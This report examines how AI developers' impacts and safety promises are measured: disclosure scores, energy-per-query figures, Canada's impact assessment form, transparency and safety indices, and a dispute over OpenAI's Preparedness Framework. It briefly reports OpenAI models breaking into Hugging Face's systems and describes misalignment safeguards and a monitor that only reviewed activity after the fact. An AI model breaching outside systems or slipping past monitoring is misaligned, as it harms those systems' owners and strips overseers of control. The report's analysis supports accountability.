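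The scale measures how much detail a reader gets. If the developer of the hypothetical model Alder 2 didn't mention bias, it would score 0. "We check Alder 2 for bias" would score 1, and "Alder 2 scores 82% on a bias benchmark" would score 2. To score 3, the developer would also have to describe the test well enough for a reader to understand it and put the result in context. The criteria are slightly different for environmental and financial costs, where a developer can score 1 by stating which chips it used and how long they ran.

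| Subject | Release reports that scored 0 | Evaluations by third parties |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance for different groups | 65% | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 154 |
| Privacy | 83% | 162 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 164 |
| Working conditions of data workers and moderators | 92% | 0 |

Developers scored 0.77 on average and third parties 2.64, but the comparison exaggerates how much more careful the third parties were. Reuel and colleagues found third-party work by searching for studies of these subjects, and a published study of bias will rarely score 0 on bias, whereas a developer scored 0 for every subject it left out.

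The published averages for each type of organization imply an average score of about 0.56 for release reports alone. Two-thirds of the possible entries in those reports were zeros, and the rest averaged about 1.7. More than half of the gap between release reports and third-party work therefore comes from subjects that developers did not cover at all.

Developers have also become less open about some subjects. The average score for environmental costs was 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022, but 0.18 for the 11 released in the same quarter of 2025. Some of that drop could be because different companies were releasing models, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines between successive releases by the same company. Meta, for example, reported on bias in detail for its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models, but only vaguely for its most recent release. However, the average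 across all subjects rose from 0.28 to 0.66 in the last quarter they studied.

Interviews with ten people at organizations that develop models suggest why. One said that companies run such evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." Another said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies report nothing to avoid looking bad. Sensitive content gets the most attention, plausibly because a chatbot that gives offensive answers embarrasses the company that sells it. These motives fit the pattern of the scores, but ten interviews are too few to establish how common they are.

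Outsiders can fill some of the gaps by testing models themselves. For example, anyone with access to a model can ask it to assess identical résumés under different names and see whether its answers change. But such tests cannot show what a company pays the people who label its data. Reuel and colleagues recorded no third-party evaluations of working conditions, which developers also covered less than any other subject. The public may have only vague commitments to go on, such as the one to "fair and ethical compensation" in Anthropic's September card.

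The study measures whether developers reported an evaluation, not whether the evaluation was good, so a thorough description of a poor test could still score 3. It also covers only effects that someone can assess from the model itself. Effects on employment and inequality depend on who uses a model and for what, so Reuel and colleagues left them out, and a developer could get a perfect score without telling the public anything about jobs.

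### Energy, the easiest effect to measure

Energy should be the easiest of these effects to compare because it has a physical unit, such as the watt-hour. A watt-hour is the energy that a one-watt device uses in an hour, so a 10-watt light bulb uses about a third of a watt-hour in two minutes.

Several companies have published figures of about that size for one chatbot query. OpenAI gave 0.34 watt-hours, Microsoft's researchers gave 0.31 and Google gave 0.24. But *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) points out that OpenAI's figure is for an average query, while the other two are medians, and that the companies' workloads and operating conditions are not known exactly.

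The difference between an average and a median can be large. Suppose people send a model 99 short questions that use 0.34 watt-hours each and one long programming task that uses 150. The median is 0.34 watt-hours, while the average is about 1.84, more than five times as much. A company could truthfully publish either figure.

The figures also depend on the system boundary, meaning which equipment the company counts. Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, a database of 134 published estimates, separates five components:

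- the specialized chips that run the model;
- the processors, memory and other parts of the server around them;
- machines that are switched on but idle, in case demand rises;
- cooling and other overhead in the building;
- the energy used to manufacture the hardware.

Google's estimate of 0.24 watt-hours per query falls to 0.10 if it counts only the active chips, so the wider boundary makes the same query look 2.4 times as demanding. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the company's figure in a blog post without describing the boundary or the method. Google's researchers wrote in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) that this made the figure impossible to compare with other estimates. Their objection is sound, although they have an interest in how Google's own figure compares.

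Bahi adjusted energy estimates to a common boundary that includes the whole server and the building's overhead. Five independent estimates for ordinary chat systems then agreed to within a factor of 1.8, which suggests that a short answer does use a few tenths of a watt-hour.

Estimates for harder tasks agree less closely. Bahi's reference value for an answer that requires extended reasoning is 4.7 watt-hours, but the range runs from 1.1 to 34, and nine of the ten underlying estimates come from one modeling study. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) lists estimates for a single model, DeepSeek-R1, that run from about 2.25 watt-hours for ordinary queries to 20.9 for queries that involve long reasoning. The higher figure also depends on hardware, because the paper calculated it by multiplying a measurement of 7.45 watt-hours on a newer chip by 2.8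 to estimate the energy that an older chip would need.

These harder tasks matter most for electricity demand. Bahi estimates that one coding agent task uses 150 watt-hours, about 440 times as much as a short answer. If a billion people each asked ten short questions a day, answering them would take about 0.14 gigawatts on average. If each person instead gave an agent one coding task a day, the average would be 6.25 gigawatts, about the output of six large nuclear reactors. A company that published only its figure for a typical chat could be accurate and still leave out most of its energy use.

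Training energy is also difficult to account for, because a company uses it once but divides it among all the queries the model answers. Suppose training Alder 2 took 50 gigawatt-hours and answering each query takes 0.34 watt-hours. If people send a billion queries a day for a year, training adds about 0.14 watt-hours to each, for a total of 0.48. With 100 million queries a day, training adds 1.37, for a total of 1.71. The model looks much worse when people use it less, even though its developer trained and ran it in the same way.

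Even a perfect energy figure would not be enough to judge environmental harm, because a watt-hour from a coal plant causes far more emissions than one from a wind farm. Readers also need to know where and when the model ran. Only three of the estimates in Bahi's database included a figure for emissions, and only four included a figure for water.

Developers could make their figures comparable by specifying what they measured. For example, the developer of Alder 2 might write, "In May, coding tasks used a median of 140 watt-hours and an average of 210, counting chips, servers, idle machines and cooling, but not training." Other developers could then publish the same measurement, or a researcher could adjust for the differences. No similar remedy exists for effects that have no unit of measurement.

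### How Canada turns answers into a level

Canada's federal government has done more than most to score effects that have no natural unit. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for an automated decision system and publish the results before the system goes into production. The directive covers the government's own use of such systems, so it does not bind AI developers, but the assessment is useful to study because its questions, its points and many of the completed forms are public.

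The department answers 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, the steps it has taken to reduce the risk. Many answers carry points, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, last updated in May 2026, gives the current maximum scores.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
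| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **Total risk points (raw impact score)** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other mitigation measures | 37 | 67 |
| **Total mitigation points** | **41** | **77** |

If a department earns less than 80% of the mitigation points, its final score equals its raw impact score. If it earns 80% or more, the tool deducts 15% from the raw score. The tool then converts the result to a percentage of the maximum and assigns one of four levels: Level I (up to 25%), Level II (26% to 50%), Level III (51% to 75%) or Level IV (76% and above).

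Suppose a department uses a system to help decide who receives a disability benefit, and the department's answers about it add up to 93 of the 169 risk points, or 55%. The system's level then depends on whether it earns 61 or 62 mitigation points.

| | 61 of 77 mitigation points (79%) | 62 of 77 mitigation points (just over 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw impact score | 93 (55%) | 93 (55%) |
| Deduction | None | 15% of 93, or about 14 points |
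| Final score | 93 (55%) | 79 (47%) |
| Level | III | II |

The tool's wording could also mean a deduction of 15 percentage points, which would leave 40%. The system would still fall to Level II.

A single mitigation point therefore changes what the department must do. At Levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), but at Level II the system can decide without direct human involvement. In earlier versions of the form, a department earned one point for logging when staff overrode the system. Logging overrides is good practice, but it is a poor reason to stop requiring a human to make the final decision.

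Any cut-off treats some similar cases differently, but the effect is larger than usual here because the deduction is all or nothing. A department that raises its mitigation score from 20% to 79% gets no reduction, while one more percentage point would take 14 points off its risk score. A gradual deduction would avoid this jump and give departments a reason to add safeguards even if they could not reach 80%.

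The instructions also give departments a reason not to look too closely, because a department that does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. But on risk questions, a department that has never studied how its system affects people with disabilities would get a lower risk score than one that had studied this and found a problem.

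Departments complete the form at the start of the design phase and again before production, so they can replace unknown answers with real ones. They must also update it on a schedule and when the system's function or scope changes.

### Two assessments of a similar system

Two completed forms show how much the result can depend on the form and on the person filling it in. In Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, an official assessed a machine learning model that sorted old employment insurance claims. The model predicted whether recalculating a claim would raise, lower or not change the benefit, so that the department could close claims where nothing would change. The official described this as a one-time exercise to reduce a backlog.

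The same official later filled in a newer version of the form for a model that did the same kind of sorting, this time to help handle about 300,000 new recalculations a year. Employment and Social Development Canada published both results.

| | First assessment (form version 0.9.1) | Later assessment (form version 0.10.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Use | One-time reduction of a backlog | Managing the workload |
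| Is the area under intense public scrutiny? | Yes (3 points) | No (0 points) |
| Does the system connect to other IT systems? | No (0 points) | Yes (4 points) |
| Raw impact score | 27 | 30 |
| Level | II | I |

The later system scored more points but got a lower level, presumably because 30 points was a smaller share of the later form's higher maximum. The first form required a peer review and a plain-language notice to the public, but the later form required neither.

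It is hard to see why the same insurance program would be under intense public scrutiny in one assessment and not in the other. The official may have had a good reason, but did not have to give it on the form. The three points that depend on this answer equal a tenth of the later system's total.

The written answers changed too. In the first assessment, the official estimated that someone wrongly denied a recalculation would lose a median of $300 and an average of $900. In the later one, the official described the same kind of error without giving an amount. Both forms rated the effect on people's finances as "little to no impact," but only the first let readers judge for themselves whether $900 was a small loss for someone who had been unemployed.

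### Why a total hides a choice of values

Commensuration is sociologists' term for expressing different qualities in a common measure. An insurer does this when it sets a payment for a lost finger, which lets it compare that injury with a broken leg. Someone had to choose the amount, because examining a finger would not reveal it.

An impact score requires the same kind of choice. Discrimination might be measured as a difference in error rates between two groups, and energy use in watt-hours. No experiment can show how many watt-hours are as bad as one unfair rejection. The score's designer decides by giving each subject a weight, and the ranking can depend entirely on those weights.

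Suppose an assessor rates two products from 0 to 10 for discrimination and for energy use.

| | Discrimination | Energy use | Total with equal weights | Total if discrimination counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring tool | 8 | 2 | 10 | 18 |
| Video generator | 3 | 9 | 12 | 15 |

The video generator scores worse with equal weights and the hiring tool scores worse if discrimination counts double, even though the ratings are the same. Choosing equal weights is also a judgment that a point of one harm is as bad as a point of the other. Adding the ratings assumes that the steps on each scale are the same size, which also causes problems in risk matrices.

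In Canada's form, a department can get up to 55 points for questions about data and up to 52 for questions about impact. In the later insurance assessment, 18 of the 30 points came from the section on data, including four because the system connected to other IT systems. The ratings for effects on rights, equality, health, income and the environment added five points in total. The "impact level" therefore partly measures how a system handles data, though a heavy weight on data may be sensible for a government that holds a lot of personal information.

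The weights also change over time. Officials explain in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024) that they set the points for a new question by judging its significance relative to the others. An older version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's tool had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions. Improving the form makes later assessments better, but readers can no longer compare their scores directly with earlier ones.

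### When assessors disagree about the effect itself

Fixing the weights would not help if assessors answered the same questions differently. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) criticized an earlier version of the Canadian form for asking "seemingly subjective" yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stakes of a decision are very high, without letting assessors elaborate. Someone who processes 1,000 claims a month might answer no, while a person waiting for one of them might answer yes.

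*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared these two points of view in Canada's immigration system. The immigration department uses software to sort visitor visa applications by complexity. The software can automatically approve an applicant's eligibility but cannot refuse anyone, and an officer makes the final decision. In its assessment, the department put the system at Level II and rated its impact on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact." Only nine of the assessment's 65 risk questions asked for a long written explanation.

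Das and colleagues then studied posts from five Reddit communities about Canadian immigration. Applicants there tried to work out together why officers had refused them and how long they would have to wait. One wrote that the official processing time had risen from about 210 days to more than 390. Another, who was pregnant, wanted her parents with her for the birth, but officers had already refused them once.

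The posts do not prove that the department's rating was wrong. Reddit users are not a representative sample, only about 5% of the posts concerned visitor visas, and the applicants described the whole visa process rather than the sorting software. The department could reasonably reply that its software probably shortens the wait for many people.

That reply depends on the scope of the form. The effect on rights looks small if the form covers only the software's own decisions and the software can only approve people. If the form covers how sorting affects everyone in the queue, the assessor must also ask who waits longer because others move ahead. Outsiders cannot answer that question because the published assessment gives little detail about how the software defines complexity or how sorting affects an application.

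Clear criteria can reduce this kind of disagreement. When Reuel and colleagues had two people independently score the same 390 items, they gave the same score 85% of the time and differed by more than one point only 4% of the time. But these annotators were judging how much detail a report contained, and it is much easier to agree that a developer described its bias test than on how much harm the bias would do.

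### Reports without a score

Governments could avoid the problems of scoring by asking for written assessments instead. The EU's Digital Services Act does this by requiring the largest online platforms and search engines to assess their systemic risks every year. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains that the Act lists four categories of systemic risk, including illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, but does not define the term. According to *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026), the Act also does not specify which rights platforms should prioritize or which indicators would show that they had infringed a right.

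The resulting reports are hard to compare. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) reviewed reports that eight platforms released between August 2024 and January 2025. Facebook and Instagram, both owned by Meta, used the same approach, but each of the other six used its own. A reader comparing the election risks posed by TikTok and YouTube would first have to reconcile two different methods.

The risks in these reports are also difficult to trace to any action. *From Reports to Reality* (2025) compared Instagram's risk assessment with its published content moderation figures and found no formal link between risks such as election disinformation and the moderation results. Instagram listed measures such as "enhanced fact-checking workflows" but did not quantify how they affected enforcement. Readers of both documents therefore could not tell whether the content Instagram removed was related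 to the risks it had identified.

A written report can include context that a score leaves out, such as whether a risk is concentrated in one country or rises before an election. But without a common method, a platform can also emphasize the risks it handles best. The AI Act's fundamental-rights assessments could have the same problem unless the EU settles on common questions during the extra time before the assessments begin.

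### What scoring does well

The best argument for Canada's approach is that a department must answer every question. In a free-form report, a writer can omit an awkward subject without anyone noticing, as developers often do in their release reports. On the Canadian form, a department must say so if it did not consult anyone outside government or if its bias testing is not public. Both insurance assessments contain those admissions, which earned no mitigation points and are publicly available.

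A score also helps a government decide which systems to examine most closely. Canada requires peer review for systems at Levels II, III and IV but not at Level I, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. Dawn Hall, an official who works on the assessments, told Kaye that the score is an important way to match the strictness of the requirements to the risk. Like a developer's capability level, the score can do this without measuring harm precisely.

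The forms have given outsiders information they could not easily get elsewhere. Will Tao, an immigration lawyer in British Columbia, relies on them to learn about the software that affects his clients, although he has criticized the process. In one case, the immigration department published a supporting analysis with its assessment of a tool for young people's work permits, which showed that travel history and country of origin affected how the tool categorized applicants. Such details are much more useful to a lawyer than the level alone.

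Departments assess themselves, which weakens the use of scores to sort cases. A department that answers optimistically can be placed at Level I, where no peer reviewer checks its answers. Officials told Kaye that assessments tend to be better when departments consult the team that oversees the process, but that departments do not have to. The government could review a random sample of Level I assessments and every case in which the mitigation deduction lowered the level. Reviewers would then see some of the systems most likely to have the wrong level without examining every system.

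Frontier developers could use the fixed questions without adding up the answers. A release report might have to cover each of the seven subjects in Reuel and colleagues' study, even if the entry for some of them was "we did not test this." That answer would still score 0 on their scale, and they found no developer that had given it. But a hospital or school considering the model would learn from it which tests it needed to run itself.

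## Indices that grade developers on what they disclose

Research groups compare each developer's system card with its safety framework and with competitors' cards, then publish the results as company scores. Few people have time to do this themselves, since a single system card can run to 200 pages. Finding out what a company was graded on still takes much longer than reading its grade.

If a developer promises to test every model for hacking ability before release, an index might give it credit for publishing the promise, for making a good promise (the tests are hard, and a worrying result delays the release), or for keeping it. These grades can differ, because a developer may keep a weak promise or break an excellent one.

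### Whether the company disclosed something

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which began in 2023, comes closest to measuring disclosure alone. A team based mainly at Stanford University asks 100 yes-or-no questions about each company's flagship model and gives one point for each yes. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), has 34 questions about the data, computing power and other resources behind the model, 30 about the model itself and 36 about its use after release. A company earns one of the points by publishing how much energy it used for the final training run, however large the figure.

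Seven companies wrote their own answers, and the researchers compiled answers for six more, including Anthropic and xAI, from public documents. Two people independently scored every answer and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then dispute their scores or disclose more.

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last with 14. IBM scored so high because it disclosed nearly everything the researchers asked about its Granite 3.3 model, but the score is not evidence that Granite is safer than Claude.

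The individual answers are often more useful than the total scores. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four published risk tests when they released the model. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers cannot tell how much the overlap raised the test scores.

A zero can also mean that the researchers missed something. For the six companies that did not write their own answers, the team had both people and an AI agent built on a Claude model search for information. On average, the agent found relevant information that people had missed on 13 questions per company, and people found information that the agent had missed on eight. The researchers combined the results, but both searches may have missed other information.

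### How much transparency has really fallen

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. Changes in method explain much of both the rise and the fall.

The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), scored ten companies on 100 questions using information they had already made public. Eight of the ten contested some of their scores. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) used the same questions, but the researchers asked companies to submit reports, which could include facts they had never published. Fourteen submitted reports and released new information on an average of 16.6 questions each, so the public learned more in 2024 largely because the researchers had asked companies for it.

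In 2025 the researchers kept only nine questions unchanged, adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones. Many of the questions became harder. A company could previously get a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even in terms as broad as "text generation." It now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have.

The researchers also scored a different set of companies in 2025. The average score of the nine companies included in both 2024 and 2025 fell by only about 5 or 6 points, compared with 17 for the index as a whole. Four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5 and pulled the 2025 average down. The harder questions may explain part of even the smaller drop, although seven of the nine companies scored lower.

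Comparing answers on the same subject gives the best evidence of a real decline. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025. Meta had stated how many chips it used to train an earlier model, but for Llama 4 it disclosed the type of chip and not the number. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Some companies have clearly become less open, but by less than the 17-point drop suggests.

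### Whether the promise is a good one

SB 53 holds large developers to whatever they write in their safety frameworks, so the quality of those commitments matters. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares twelve companies' frameworks with how industries such as nuclear power and aviation manage risk. It uses 65 weighted criteria, divided into four groups that count equally: how a company identifies risks, analyzes them, reduces them and governs the whole process.

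Each criterion has seven possible scores. A framework that does not mention the subject gets 0%, one that covers it in little detail gets 25%, and one that meets the highest possible standard gets 100%. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider."

Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. These scores are low partly because the standard comes from industries with decades more experience. But a framework that matched the best company on every criterion would score 54%, so most companies could triple their score by adopting what their competitors already promise. They could improve most on governance, such as risk committees and audits, where combining the best existing provisions would score 75% and the median company scores 20%.

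Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they check whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is well designed. A developer could get credit for a precise threshold that is much too high to catch a dangerous model. The score goes beyond disclosure by showing whether a company has made the kinds of promises that careful companies make, but it does not measure the quality of those promises.

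The scores also go out of date. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its scaling policy. Version 3.0 has since narrowed the promise to pause training, and Zhu found that companies do not announce every such change. The researchers also disclose a possible conflict of interest. Their organization, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates that came third.

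The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) depends more on expert judgment. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI and other technologies, gave seven experts evidence on nine companies, organized under 37 indicators in six areas. The evidence came from public sources and a survey of the companies. Each expert graded every area from A to F and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged the grades.

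In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta got a D+. Two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, each got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. The weakest area was existential safety, which covers preparation for AI that could threaten humanity's survival, and no company got above a D+ in it.

Experts can mark a company down for a vague threshold that a checklist would count as present. But the institute keeps the experts' individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell which facts lowered a company's score. For example, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D- for safety frameworks, although neither has published one. The institute says their ratings largely reflect China's regulatory environment. Stelling and colleagues grade only published frameworks, so they did not score either company.

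### Whether the company kept it

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assesses sixteen companies on eight commitments they had made, covering subjects such as outside testing, security and watermarking. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

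OpenAI scored highest with 83%, the average was 53%, and Apple came last with 13%. Apple signed in July 2024, a year after the first group, so it had less time to act. The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that the company had kept its commitment, so the study measures how well companies document compliance, not whether they comply. A company might guard its model weights well and have good reasons not to describe how, and only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly. Wang and colleagues also excluded news reports and leaks, because they wanted companies to control their own scores. This made the comparison fairer, but a company could not lose a point even if a newspaper had shown that it broke a commitment.

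A promise to publish something is the easiest kind to check. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI's framework 75% for its commitment to disclose risk assessments to the public. They also note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite committing to share its evaluation results. They take each framework at face value, so the missing card did not lower the score.

The Future of Life Institute's experts consider developers' conduct. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), they criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping pledges to pause if their models approached certain dangers. Although a company that withdraws a pledge before it applies has not strictly broken it, the withdrawal is a reason to trust its next pledge less. An expert can take that into account, but a checklist of current promises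 would not include it.

Conduct can also change soon after a grade comes out. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, about a month before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI ranked first for risk assessment in that edition, and readers who look up the grade today may not realize that it predates the breach.

### Why the rankings disagree

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta appear in all four studies, though two of the studies graded Google DeepMind instead of Google as a whole.

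| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency index, 2025 (out of 100) | 46 | 35 | 41 | 31 |
| Safety frameworks (Stelling and colleagues) | 34% | 33% | 20% | 21% |
| AI Safety Index, July 2026 (A+ is 4.3) | 2.66 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | 2.01 (C) | 1.32 (D+) |
| White House commitments, to the end of 2024 | At least 60% | 83% | At least 60% | At least 60% |

Google scores six points higher than OpenAI on the transparency index but 13 points lower for its safety framework. The index covers many subjects besides safety, and Google did better on some of them. It earned four of the 12 points for explaining how it acquired training data, while OpenAI earned one. On the ten questions about risks and safeguards, OpenAI earned seven points and Google three. OpenAI therefore discloses more about safety according to both studies.

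Stelling and colleagues scored Meta one point above Google on frameworks, but Meta is far behind Google on the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. Stelling and colleagues credited Meta for describing specific ways its models could cause a catastrophe, and marked Google down for discretionary phrases such as "if deemed necessary." The one-point lead means almost nothing, because scorers often had to choose between 25% and 50% on a single criterion. The index's overall grade also covers much more than frameworks. For frameworks alone, its experts gave Google a C and Meta a C-, so the two studies differ very little.

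OpenAI's lead on the White House commitments may be partly due to its products. Several indicators concern watermarks and other ways to identify AI-generated images and audio. OpenAI sells image and audio generators, so it has more opportunity to satisfy these indicators than Anthropic, whose models produce text.

Five companies, these four and xAI, appear in all of the first three studies. Anthropic comes first and xAI last in all three. A rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are, from 1 (identical) through 0 (unrelated) to -1 (reversed). Among these five companies, the rank correlation is 0.7 between the transparency index and the framework scores, and 0.9 between the AI Safety Index and each of the other two.

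Those figures make the studies look more consistent than they are. Without Anthropic and xAI, the correlation between the transparency index and the framework scores drops from 0.7 to -0.5. The three remaining companies are too few for that number to mean much, but the drop shows that the agreement comes from Anthropic and xAI. An investor could reasonably conclude from these studies that Anthropic documents its practices better than xAI, but the studies disagree on whether Google does better than OpenAI.

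### How weights can reverse a ranking

A company's rank, like an impact score, can depend on the choice of weights. Suppose an index grades two invented companies, Birch and Cedar, on how much they disclose and how good their promises are.

| | Disclosure | Quality of promises | Total if disclosure counts for 50% | Total if disclosure counts for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birch | 80 | 40 | 60 | 56 |
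| Cedar | 50 | 65 | 57.5 | 59 |

Birch wins if the two subjects count equally, and Cedar wins if disclosure counts for 40%. They tie when it counts for about 45%.

The transparency index gives every question one point, so a subject's weight depends on how many questions it has. There are 12 questions about acquiring data and five about risks, which makes data acquisition count more than twice as much as risks. In the AI Safety Index, seven experts each choose their own weights, which the public does not see.

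Some rankings would stay the same under almost any change of weights. On the transparency index, Anthropic earned 13 points that OpenAI did not, while OpenAI earned only two that Anthropic did not, for its rewards to people who report flaws and its policy on deleting user data. Those two questions would each have to count more than six times as much as each of the other 13 to put OpenAI ahead. An index could usefully publish this check for every pair of companies ranked next to each other.

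Letter grades add another arbitrary boundary. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C in July because its score of 2.28 was 0.02 below the 2.3 that a C+ represents. Google DeepMind also received a C, with a score of 2.01.

### Do the indices reward paperwork?

Companies can raise their scores by putting more effort into the forms. On the transparency index, the seven companies that wrote their own answers averaged 54, while the six that left the work to the researchers averaged 25. AI21 Labs gained 19 points after it saw its initial score and responded. Almost all of IBM's answers follow the format of the researchers' sample answers. On some questions, a company can get the point by stating that it does not have the information and naming the supplier that does.

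Effort does not explain the whole gap. Six of the questions concern facts that are public by nature, such as whether a company has released its model's weights, so a company gains nothing on them by filling in a form. Companies that wrote their own answers still averaged 4.6 points on these questions, compared with 3.5 for the others. They seem to be somewhat more open anyway, although the difference here is much smaller than in total scores.

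The main reply to the objection is that the reports companies prepare for the index can themselves inform the public. In their reports for the 2024 edition, several companies published figures for the first time on the computing power behind their flagship models. The index may also have led companies to disclose more about security. Wang and colleagues found that 11 of 16 companies had not published adequate information about protecting model weights by the end of 2024, whereas eight of the 13 companies in the 2025 transparency index had. Wan and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to new disclosures that companies made for the index. The two studies cover different companies and use different questions, so the figures are not directly comparable.

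Fixed questions also make omissions visible, as they do on Canada's assessment form, and companies sometimes explain why they left something out. Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 questions by saying the information was proprietary. Google gave more specific reasons for some of its refusals, such as the risk that figures on computing power would help competitors work out its methods. Readers who reject these reasons can still see what each company declined to disclose and challenge it.

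This pressure works only on companies that care about the result. In 2024, 74% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, but only 30% did in 2025, according to the website of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One of the companies that gave reasons said its team was too busy. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta all scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but have little to gain from reaching the top.

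There is much less evidence that grades change how companies build or release models. Four leading developers weakened their pause pledges between 2024 and 2026, while the Future of Life Institute was grading them. Meta rose from sixth to fourth after publishing a fuller safety framework, but legal deadlines were approaching in the United States and Europe, and these may have influenced Meta more than its grade did.

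New laws will also make scores harder to interpret. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent legislation increasingly direct information into confidential channels. If a developer moved a test result from its public system card to its confidential Model Report, its transparency score could fall even though officials knew no less. The EU's required summary of training data should raise scores if companies comply, because Wan and colleagues matched their questions to the official template. That rise would reflect the law rather than a new willingness to be open.

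Graders could make their results clearer by giving each company three separate grades, for what it disclosed, how good its promises are and whether it kept them. Each grade should include its date and the version of the document it is based on. The third grade would often have to be "unknown," because a company's own publications are rarely enough to show that it did what it promised.

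## Checking a claim of compliance from outside

In February 2026, less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, used OpenAI's own publications to argue that the company had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards required by its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

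OpenAI had published a lot of evidence about this model, so the case is a good test of how far an outsider can trace a claim of compliance.

### What the framework required

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 5, 2026), the company explained that it had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out because the model had passed all three tests that OpenAI used as warning signs.

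The April 2025 version of the framework, then in use, has a table matching each capability level with the risk it creates and the safeguards it requires. For a High cybersecurity rating, OpenAI listed safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment." These protect against a model causing harm on its own initiative, unlike the safeguards against misuse by users.

The Midas Project argued that the High rating had triggered this requirement and that OpenAI had not met it. OpenAI answered that it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. In the system card, it called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in future versions.

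The framework's wording partly supports OpenAI. The table's risk column mentions long-range autonomy when describing how a model might get around OpenAI's monitoring, and a model that cannot work alone for long is less likely to do that. However, the safeguards column does not make the requirement depend on long-range autonomy. Elsewhere, the framework lists a lack of autonomous capability among the arguments OpenAI can make in a safeguards report, the internal document that assesses whether its protections are adequate. This suggests that OpenAI was supposed to make its case about autonomy in such a report rather than treat the requirement as inapplicable.

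The Midas Project's reading of the words therefore seems better, although OpenAI may have honestly meant something else. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

### Where an outsider gets stuck

| Link | What an outsider can find | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | The framework's text | Whether the safeguards depend on long-range autonomy |
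| Evidence | Detailed hacking tests and results from outside testers | How OpenAI concluded that the model lacked long-range autonomy |
| Model version | Two outside testers had a "near-final, representative version" | How that version differed from the released one |
| Action | OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model | Whether that use was "large-scale" |

The action is unusually easy to trace because OpenAI disclosed a weakness in its monitoring in the system card. It had been monitoring internal use for five months, but its system reviewed the model's activity only afterward, so it could not stop harm in progress. OpenAI wrote that this would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. If the Midas Project is right about the rule, this disclosure comes close to proving the breach.

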